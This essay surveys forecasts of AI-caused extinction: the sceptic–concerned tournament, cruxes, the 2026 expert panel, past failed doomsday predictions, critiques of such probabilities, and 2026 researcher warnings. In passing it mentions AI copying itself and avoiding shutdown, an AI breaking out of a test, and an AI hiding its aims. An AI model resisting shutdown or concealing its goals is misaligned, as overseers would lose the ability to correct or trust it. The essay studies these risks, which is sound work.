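Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

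| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were starting to take the danger seriously, which had nothing to do with the sceptics. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The medians don't show how much estimates varied within each group. The least worried member of the concerned group and the most worried sceptic finished with estimates less than half a percentage point apart.

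Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their summaries of their opponents' case closely matched what the opponents wrote. A few still felt misunderstood, and people can repeat an argument without appreciating its strength. But the sceptics do seem to have known the case for concern, which weighs against Field's suggestion, based on a survey of AI researchers, that scepticism comes largely from unfamiliarity.

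### Cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted cruxes that events would settle by 2030, so the two sides could learn something well before 2100. Together with the participants, they came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising.

For a forecast to be consistent, today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

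risk now = P(crux) × risk if it happens + (1 − P(crux)) × risk if it does not

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk from AI at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures average to her current 20%. The question is a fairly good crux because either outcome would noticeably change her estimate.

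Learning the answer to a question brings two people closer together if they disagree about whether an event will happen but agree about how it would change the risk. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI makes the economy explode by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives the economic explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. In 2030 they will know whether it happened and will agree almost completely about the risk.

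The real participants disagreed about both. These are the medians for six of the questions. Each median may come from a different person, so the rows do not fit the formula exactly.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
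| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Technology that could cause extinction is on the way | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves new problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

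Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the METR question would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents more than any other question, but only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The effect is small because, as the table shows, the typical sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold to only 1% if METR found these abilities, and the typical concerned participant's would still be above 20% if it did not.

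A sceptic's current estimate of the risk also limits how likely they can consider a large increase in that estimate. Someone at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 1-in-10 chance of later reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The same calculation allows at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever reaching 20%. A sceptic who thinks next year's evidence will probably be alarming should therefore already have a higher estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that when people disagree this much, there is probably no single question that would settle the matter, since they would have noticed it and disagreed less to begin with.

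Several events together could still have a larger effect than any one of them. Participants did not say how they would update if, for example, METR's finding, a major war and a failed attempt to shut a system down all occurred, so the 5% is not a limit on the combined effect of events by 2030.

Many popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The typical participant on either side would not have changed their estimate at all after learning that American economic growth had exceeded 4% a year, that AI risk had become a party-political issue, or that the government had made companies test their models. On the question about mathematics, AI's results in 2026 look like a clear yes. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned participants did, and neither side expected it to tell them much about the risk. So neither group would have considered the Navier–Stokes result a good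 reason to become much more worried about extinction.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face comes closer to what the sceptics said would shift their views. They distrusted long theoretical arguments but were willing to respond to real demonstrations, and this was one. It meets only part of their description, though, because evading shutdown and gaining resources is much harder for an AI system than breaking out of one badly built test.

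The most informative questions for each side included whether people they respected would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because such a change would signal surprising new evidence. It could also be deference, in which case the members of each group are partly waiting for one another to change their minds.

### Four sources of disagreement

The two sides expected different things over the long run in four areas:

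- how soon AI will be far more capable than people in every important field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The difficulty of killing everyone, which RAND's study examines, explains only part of the gap. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics thought this much more likely than an existential catastrophe, so they were expecting some people to survive. But the concerned group's median was still 32 times the sceptics', even for an outcome that didn't require everyone to die.

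Broader differences in outlook lay behind these four. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so predicting extinction within a lifetime seemed strange to them. The concerned participants started from the extinction of mammoths and other large animals after a more intelligent species arrived. Each side also thought the other relied on too many assumptions. Sceptics said AI could kill everyone only if a long series of things went wrong, while concerned participants said humanity's survival depended on many things going right. Carlsmith and Soares had the same dispute, and two months of discussion did not resolve it here either.

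In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This too suggests that the two sides differ in outlook, and not just over how neural networks behave. Some people may see civilisation as fragile and others as resilient.

### Near agreement over a thousand years

The sceptics took AI risk seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The sceptics also gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%.

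Most of the disagreement disappeared when Rosenberg and colleagues extended the period to a thousand years and widened the range of bad outcomes. The outcomes were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

The remaining difference is largely about timing. Participants estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future, with as much power over people as people now have over other species. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Rodriguez remarked to Karger that many sceptics apparently also expected things to go badly, but later.

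That is slightly oversimplified, because extinction is only one of the listed outcomes, and a sceptic could reach 30% by expecting mostly misery. If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant annual risk, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, over twenty times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. Either they expected most of the bad outcomes to be less severe than existential catastrophe, or they thought the danger would be much lower this century than later.

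The risk of extinction in the coming decades depends mostly on timing. Someone who expects AI to take over in 2450 can share nearly all the long-term worries of someone who expects it in 2045 and still reasonably think that it will kill nobody alive today. But the sceptics' position becomes hard to defend if powerful AI arrives much sooner than they expected and they have no separate reason to think it safe.

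### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, about once a month. The panel began in 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the institute's survey of May and June 2026, in which panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

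| Median expert: global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Panellists who saw more risk in rapid progress mostly argued that it would leave society less time to adapt. Others expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause at least one such disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050.

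These figures for global catastrophe resemble the ones from 2022, when the superforecasters said about 2% and the AI experts 12%. The new panel's median expert gives estimates across nearly the same range, depending on the assumed speed of progress. But the 2022 superforecasters gave low estimates even when they assumed that general AI would arrive by 2070, so speed alone probably doesn't explain the earlier dispute. Even under rapid progress, the 2026 experts were slightly less worried than the 2022 AI experts were with no assumption about speed, perhaps because the newer panel draws on a much wider range of people.

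Experts and superforecasters have meanwhile come to give similar dates for advanced AI. In 2022 the superforecasters expected it in 2060 and the experts in 2046. In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, which used a different definition, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters had more reason to change their forecasts than anyone else in the 2022 tournament, because AI's progress had surprised them more. The 2026 survey had no question about extinction, so it does not show whether their estimate of that risk has changed as well.

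### Which scenario 2026 resembles

Several of the year's most important results came after the panel had answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic followed in November.

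There were signs of this in the spring. The panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median forecasts were between three and four hours. In May, with the survey still open and more than seven months of the year left, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

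In mathematics and software, AI is already more than a "capable assistant", and the slow scenario looks wrong. The rapid scenario would require much more progress, with AI matching the best people at all mental work and at physical work by 2030. A proof about fluid flow is not evidence that AI can do physical work such as rewiring a house. METR also found that AI still needs people for the most important parts of training new models. On balance, 2026 looks more like the early stages of the rapid scenario than of the slow one, with physical work the largest doubt.

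How much this should change an estimate depends on how likely the rapid scenario now seems. If these two scenarios were the only possibilities, someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance should put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, and someone who gives it 75% should put the risk at 8%. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts for extinction from AI were between a sixth and a quarter of those for catastrophe. Applying the same fractions here gives a 0.7% to 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. This is only a rough guide to what the panel might have said, because the fractions come from a different group of people.

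Society's response, one of the four sources of disagreement, has also started to change. The median panellist gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count as blocking an initial release, because the models were already available, but it suggests that governments may act sooner than many expected. The concerned participants of 2023 lowered their estimates after seeing much weaker signs of a response.

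### Metaculus and other forecasters

Hadshar quotes 2023 forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of a large community of volunteers. The forecasts were about a 4% chance that an AI failure would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 1.9% chance of extinction from AI. Both lie between the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. They also imply that nearly half of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, a much higher fraction than either of those groups gave. The website's forecasters have a good record on questions that resolve soon, but no one can score these forecasts until 2100, and forecasters would earn no points for correctly predicting extinction.

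A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that Metaculus and a team called Samotsvety, both of which stood out in a 2023 forecasting competition, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this is a tiny sample and that members of the same communities influence each other. Still, it shows that good forecasting does not always produce a low estimate of extinction risk.

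## Past predictions of catastrophe and whether such probabilities can be trusted

Because nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, many people judge today's warnings by older ones. They argue that predictions of doom have always failed, so today's will too. One of the best-known predicted dates for doomsday, Friday, 13 November 2026, has passed.

It came from a paper in the journal Science. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In their model people help each other survive, so a larger population grows faster, and each doubling uses up about half of the time left before a final date:

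population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

The formula predicts an infinite population in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. According to the paper, people would not starve but be "squeezed to death". The formula gives 5.5 billion people for 1993, which is about right, and 17 billion for 2016, more than twice the real number.

The exact date, November 13, 2026, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the population biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Two weeks after the paper came out, Science News ran the story under the title *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). But the paper described only what would happen if growth continued as before, and it recommended cutting the average family to just over two children. The world average is now a little over two, mostly because people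 chose smaller families. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected doomsday and thought some limit on growth would develop.

### Nuclear war, famine and the end of civilisation

In 1960 the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told American scientists, in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, that if enough countries made enough nuclear bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. He called it a certainty that, unless governments agreed to stop testing, "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

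It seems generous to Snow to say that governments partly heeded his warning when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all but underground nuclear tests in 1963. China got the bomb in 1964 and stockpiles kept growing until the 1980s, yet no nuclear weapon exploded outside a test. Snow's mistake was to claim certainty. If the chance had been 5% a year, the risk over ten years would have been 40%, and ten years without an explosion would not have been very surprising.

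The biologist Paul Ehrlich has a worse record. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" despite any emergency programmes (quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, 2026). Famines killed millions in that decade, not hundreds of millions, and new varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests. In the 2010s famine killed 1.1 million people, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026).

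World Hunger Education Service's *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* defends Ehrlich on the grounds that famines did recur and affected hundreds of millions of people, but he had predicted that hundreds of millions would die. His defenders can't claim that his warning prevented the disaster either, since he had said that nothing could. The warning also did harm, because his emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies, according to *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*.

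Governments did heed a warning about the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, countries agreed two years later to restrict the gases, and the layer is now slowly recovering. Unlike in Snow's case, scientists could measure the damage and watch it shrink. Someone who looked only at the outcome might still count this as another disaster that never came.

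In 2003, Martin Rees gave "our present civilisation on earth" no better than even odds of surviving the century, as quoted by Tickell in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. Some later summaries turned this into a 50% chance of extinction, but Rees said no when asked in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* whether his book predicted the end of the world. Even odds over 97 years imply an annual risk of about 0.7%, which would have left civilisation an 85% chance of reaching 2026, so its survival since 2003 hardly tests the estimate. The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, criticised the estimate as little better than guesswork, an objection that doesn't depend on what happens by 2100.

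Unlike these people, Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist at the University of Arizona, predicted that everyone would die. In 2018 he said that climate change would cause human extinction no later than 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *All the usual culprits prophesying disaster with AI putting its oar in* (2026). With less than four weeks of 2026 left, over eight billion people are alive. But McPherson's views never represented climate science, and Newshub's *Scientists secretly believe we're all going to die soon* (2018) found little support for them among other researchers.

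Warnings of lesser disasters sometimes come true. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On Metaculus, where Hickman works, the community put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022. Two days before the second forecast, Al Jazeera had published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

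### Why the record contains no correct prediction of extinction

Anyone alive to check past predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, even if humanity survived only by luck. A few decades of failed predictions, like humanity's survival since 1945, are therefore only weak evidence that the danger was small.

The failed predictions do count against particular people and methods. Anyone who was nearly certain of extinction by a date that has passed was almost certainly wrong about the risk. Von Foerster's formula and Ehrlich's book both went wrong by extending a trend without accounting for what people would do about it. That is a fair reason to be suspicious of any argument about AI that assumes nobody will react, but a weaker reason to doubt one that explains why people might react too late.

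### Nuclear near misses

Nuclear war also has a record of near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By some accounts its captain wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 a training exercise on American warning computers looked like a real Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

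These cases show that the world has come close to nuclear war since 1945, but not how close. Suppose there have been five such moments. If each had a 50% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all five was only 3%, so 50% is probably too high. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding war was 59%, and if each had a 1% chance, it was 95%. It is hard to tell from the absence of war which of the last two estimates is closer to the truth, yet if near misses continue at the same rate, they imply very different risks of war over the next 75 years, about 37% and 5%.

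Some people think Petrov's decision shows that peace depended on one man's judgement, while others think it shows that the system's human check worked. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm it.

Hickman cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compares forecasting the use of nuclear weapons from this record to forecasting an American presidential election from only the contests held before 1804. Acton still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, because it makes people ask which events would raise the risk. The record is even thinner for extinction. Near misses are evidence about how a nuclear war might start, but models of nuclear winter suggest some people would survive one.

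### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Other critics object to the probabilities themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who see AI as a normal technology, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

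The inductive way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of other drivers in the same city. People have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that this would be the risk from today's systems, not from the ones people fear.

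One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to deduce it from a reliable model. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and how governments react to it.

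The remaining estimates are subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. The participants' written explanations contained hardly any quantitative models, only speculation that anyone might offer.

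They argue that a good track record would not help much either. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability that low, and the cautious forecaster loses very little on each. Under the logarithmic rule, a standard scoring method, the average gap between their scores is around 0.0001 points per question, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3. It would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher.

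That overstates the difficulty, because the two forecasters answer different questions, very few of which concern rare events. Looking at the rare events alone is much easier. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of a thousand unrelated events should see about ten of them happen. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will. If the forecasts were right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 1 in 23,000. Forecasters who wildly exaggerate the chances of ordinary rare events could therefore be identified fairly quickly. Skill at forecasting those events might still not carry over to extinction, so the lack of similar cases is the stronger part of the argument.

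### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are inflated, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to a 0% forecast for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. They acknowledge reasons for underestimation too, but leave them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a principle about government, so it gives no reason to think the true risk is lower.

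David Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion by examining individual causes. He argues that Toby Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are far higher than the evidence supports. Ord himself doubts that warming could kill everyone directly, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the risk from engineered pathogens much lower than Ord does. This gives Thorstad's argument some support, although Ord's figures also cover catastrophes short of extinction. Thorstad also worries that when researchers study a danger closely and find it less likely to end humanity, people shift their concern to dangers that are harder to study.

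Ord's estimates do fit this pattern, since almost all of his total comes from causes with no track record. But there is also an innocent explanation, which is that well-studied dangers are mostly old ones that humanity has long survived, while a new technology is harder to study and may be more dangerous. Thorstad's criticism is more persuasive about the particular numbers he examines than as a general rule for reducing the others.

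### Replies in defence of the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on these particular probabilities, but they say explicitly that they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. Some replies overlook this distinction, such as Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), which accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

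A better reply is that people cannot avoid relying on rough and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is itself a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch that killed its crew, although they too had no large statistical trials to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same kind of judgement when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The first commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so uncertain.

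Hickman adds that numbers communicate better than phrases such as "very unlikely", which people interpret very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI while giving an estimate of 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that about a thousand times too high for an optimist, and take it as a sign that numbers confuse people. The example could equally support using numbers, since Khan's estimate showed what she meant by optimism.

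Stating risks as numbers also makes mistakes easier to find, including one of Hickman's. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of a cyberattack that would raise it to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk alone contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's whole estimate. If the sceptic had said only "negligible" and "more worrying", the inconsistency would have gone unnoticed.

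None of this makes the estimates accurate. A researcher writing in Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests first working out how high the risk would have to be to change a particular decision. If a safety measure is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.1%, people who estimate the risk at 1% and 10% don't need to settle their disagreement, but someone who estimates it at 0.01% would still object. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence behind the probabilities and recommends that officials also use ways of describing uncertainty that don't require a probability.

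### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation can give a very low risk and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

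The first term covers the case in which the argument is right, and the second covers the case in which it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, and about one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw. If this one is flawed, suppose the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The first term is then about one in a billion, and the second is about one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

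More than one argument in a thousand is probably flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, staff get about 1 to 2% of doses wrong. Physicists make serious errors too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

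The RHIC collider at Brookhaven in New York State, which smashes tiny particles together at nearly the speed of light, began work in 2000. Some people had feared that it could create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the Moon or stars. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

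That analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, over a million times the reported risk. The safety case did have a gap, because it did not account for the fact that only survivors can look back. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after RHIC had run for five years. They corrected for it and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year, so the collider was no more dangerous than its operators had thought despite the flaw in the argument. This matters for the second term of the formula, because many bad arguments for safety are about things that are in fact safe.

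The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which critics feared might create a black hole, guarded better against error. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate immediately. If they didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, as a dangerous one would have to. If they could, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see.

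Mangano later spoke of odds below one in 10^40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small. Ord and colleagues thought the collider's safety report should not settle the question, though they did not claim that the collider was dangerous. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument that it was.

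One objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

### Confident reassurance and confident alarm

The formula applies equally to arguments that disaster is nearly certain. The first row below is the example from Ord and colleagues. The other rows use invented figures for the chance that an argument is flawed and the risk of disaster if it is.

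| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 1 in a million |
| 0.01% | 10% | 1% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 10% | 1% | 4.6% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 1% | 90% |

Yann LeCun's estimate of the risk that AI wipes out humanity is below 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy's is 99.9%. Justifying either figure would take an argument about machines nobody has built that is more reliable than most published science. In the table, allowing for a 10% chance of error makes the low estimate eleven times as high and makes survival a hundred times as likely under the high one. It hardly changes the 5% estimate. The two extremes remain far apart after the correction, so a person who accepts the last row still has reason to be very frightened, while one who accepts the second may reasonably be more worried about other things.

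The weak point is the third column, the risk if the argument is flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, or the risk if it is, so these figures are guesses as well. A worried person might put 20% in that column and a sceptic one in a million, and they can't use the formula to settle which is right.

Like the collider physicists, both sides could still offer several arguments that don't all depend on the same assumption. A sceptic might argue that AI systems won't seek power, that they would lose if they tried, and that people would step in after the first serious accident. If each argument independently had a 10% chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a thousand. But they are not independent, because an AI much more capable than the sceptic expects could make the second and third fail together, and might hide its aims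 well enough to make the first look true.

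## Public statements by AI researchers, companies and governments

For decades, most people who warned that AI might cause human extinction were philosophers such as Bostrom or independent researchers such as Yudkowsky. By September 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies were giving the same warning about their own work, and the president of the United States was calling it a hoax. The researchers mostly repeated existing arguments, but their statements are still evidence because they have seen systems and plans that outsiders have not.

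### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed when the statement was released. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. An online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, notes that executives from Microsoft and Google signed but none from Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist.

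The organisers thought experts found it hard to voice such concerns, and wanted them to see how many others felt the same. They kept the sentence short and included no probability or date. Someone who put the risk at 1 in 1,000 could readily sign it, so the signatures show that the signatories thought the danger worth reducing, but not how likely they thought it was.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, among them Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000,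 including five Nobel laureates. The call does not mention extinction, and people could support it because they feared for their jobs or objected on religious grounds, so the number is better evidence of how widely worry about superintelligence had spread than of what experts believed.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had absorbed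 it but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

Coxon also wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post passed 150 million views within days. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time people who still worked at the companies agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop such a plan. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

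Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine such warnings. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who proved the 2021 theorem about avoiding shutdown and had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI found the pace of development terrifying and thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the bad outcomes, but he did not know what probability to give "literal extinction".

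Paul Christiano has argued that even an AI in full control might spare people. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), published on 9 September, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. This implies a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years. He added that most people could die if it happened, which would fall short of extinction. In a BBC interview the same day, Hinton called a 10% risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years "not unreasonable".

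| Who | Position in September 2026 | Chance | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Had just left Anthropic | None given | AI could kill everyone | By 2030 |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Independent | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI wipes out humanity | 10 years |
| Paul Christiano | Joining OpenAI's board | 4%, 15% | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year, 3 years |
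| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | Unsure | Literal extinction | None given |

Hinton's 10% within ten years implies a higher annual risk than the 10 to 20% within thirty years that he gave in 2024. Spread evenly, it is about 1% a year, roughly 1.4 to 3 times what his earlier estimate implied. He has not been consistent, though. *The Problem* quotes him in April 2024 putting the "existential threat" at more than 50%. Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that the typical researcher gave for loss of control in the 2022 survey, but Hubinger's is much more alarming because it covers only a decade, while the survey question had no end date.

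### What the companies said

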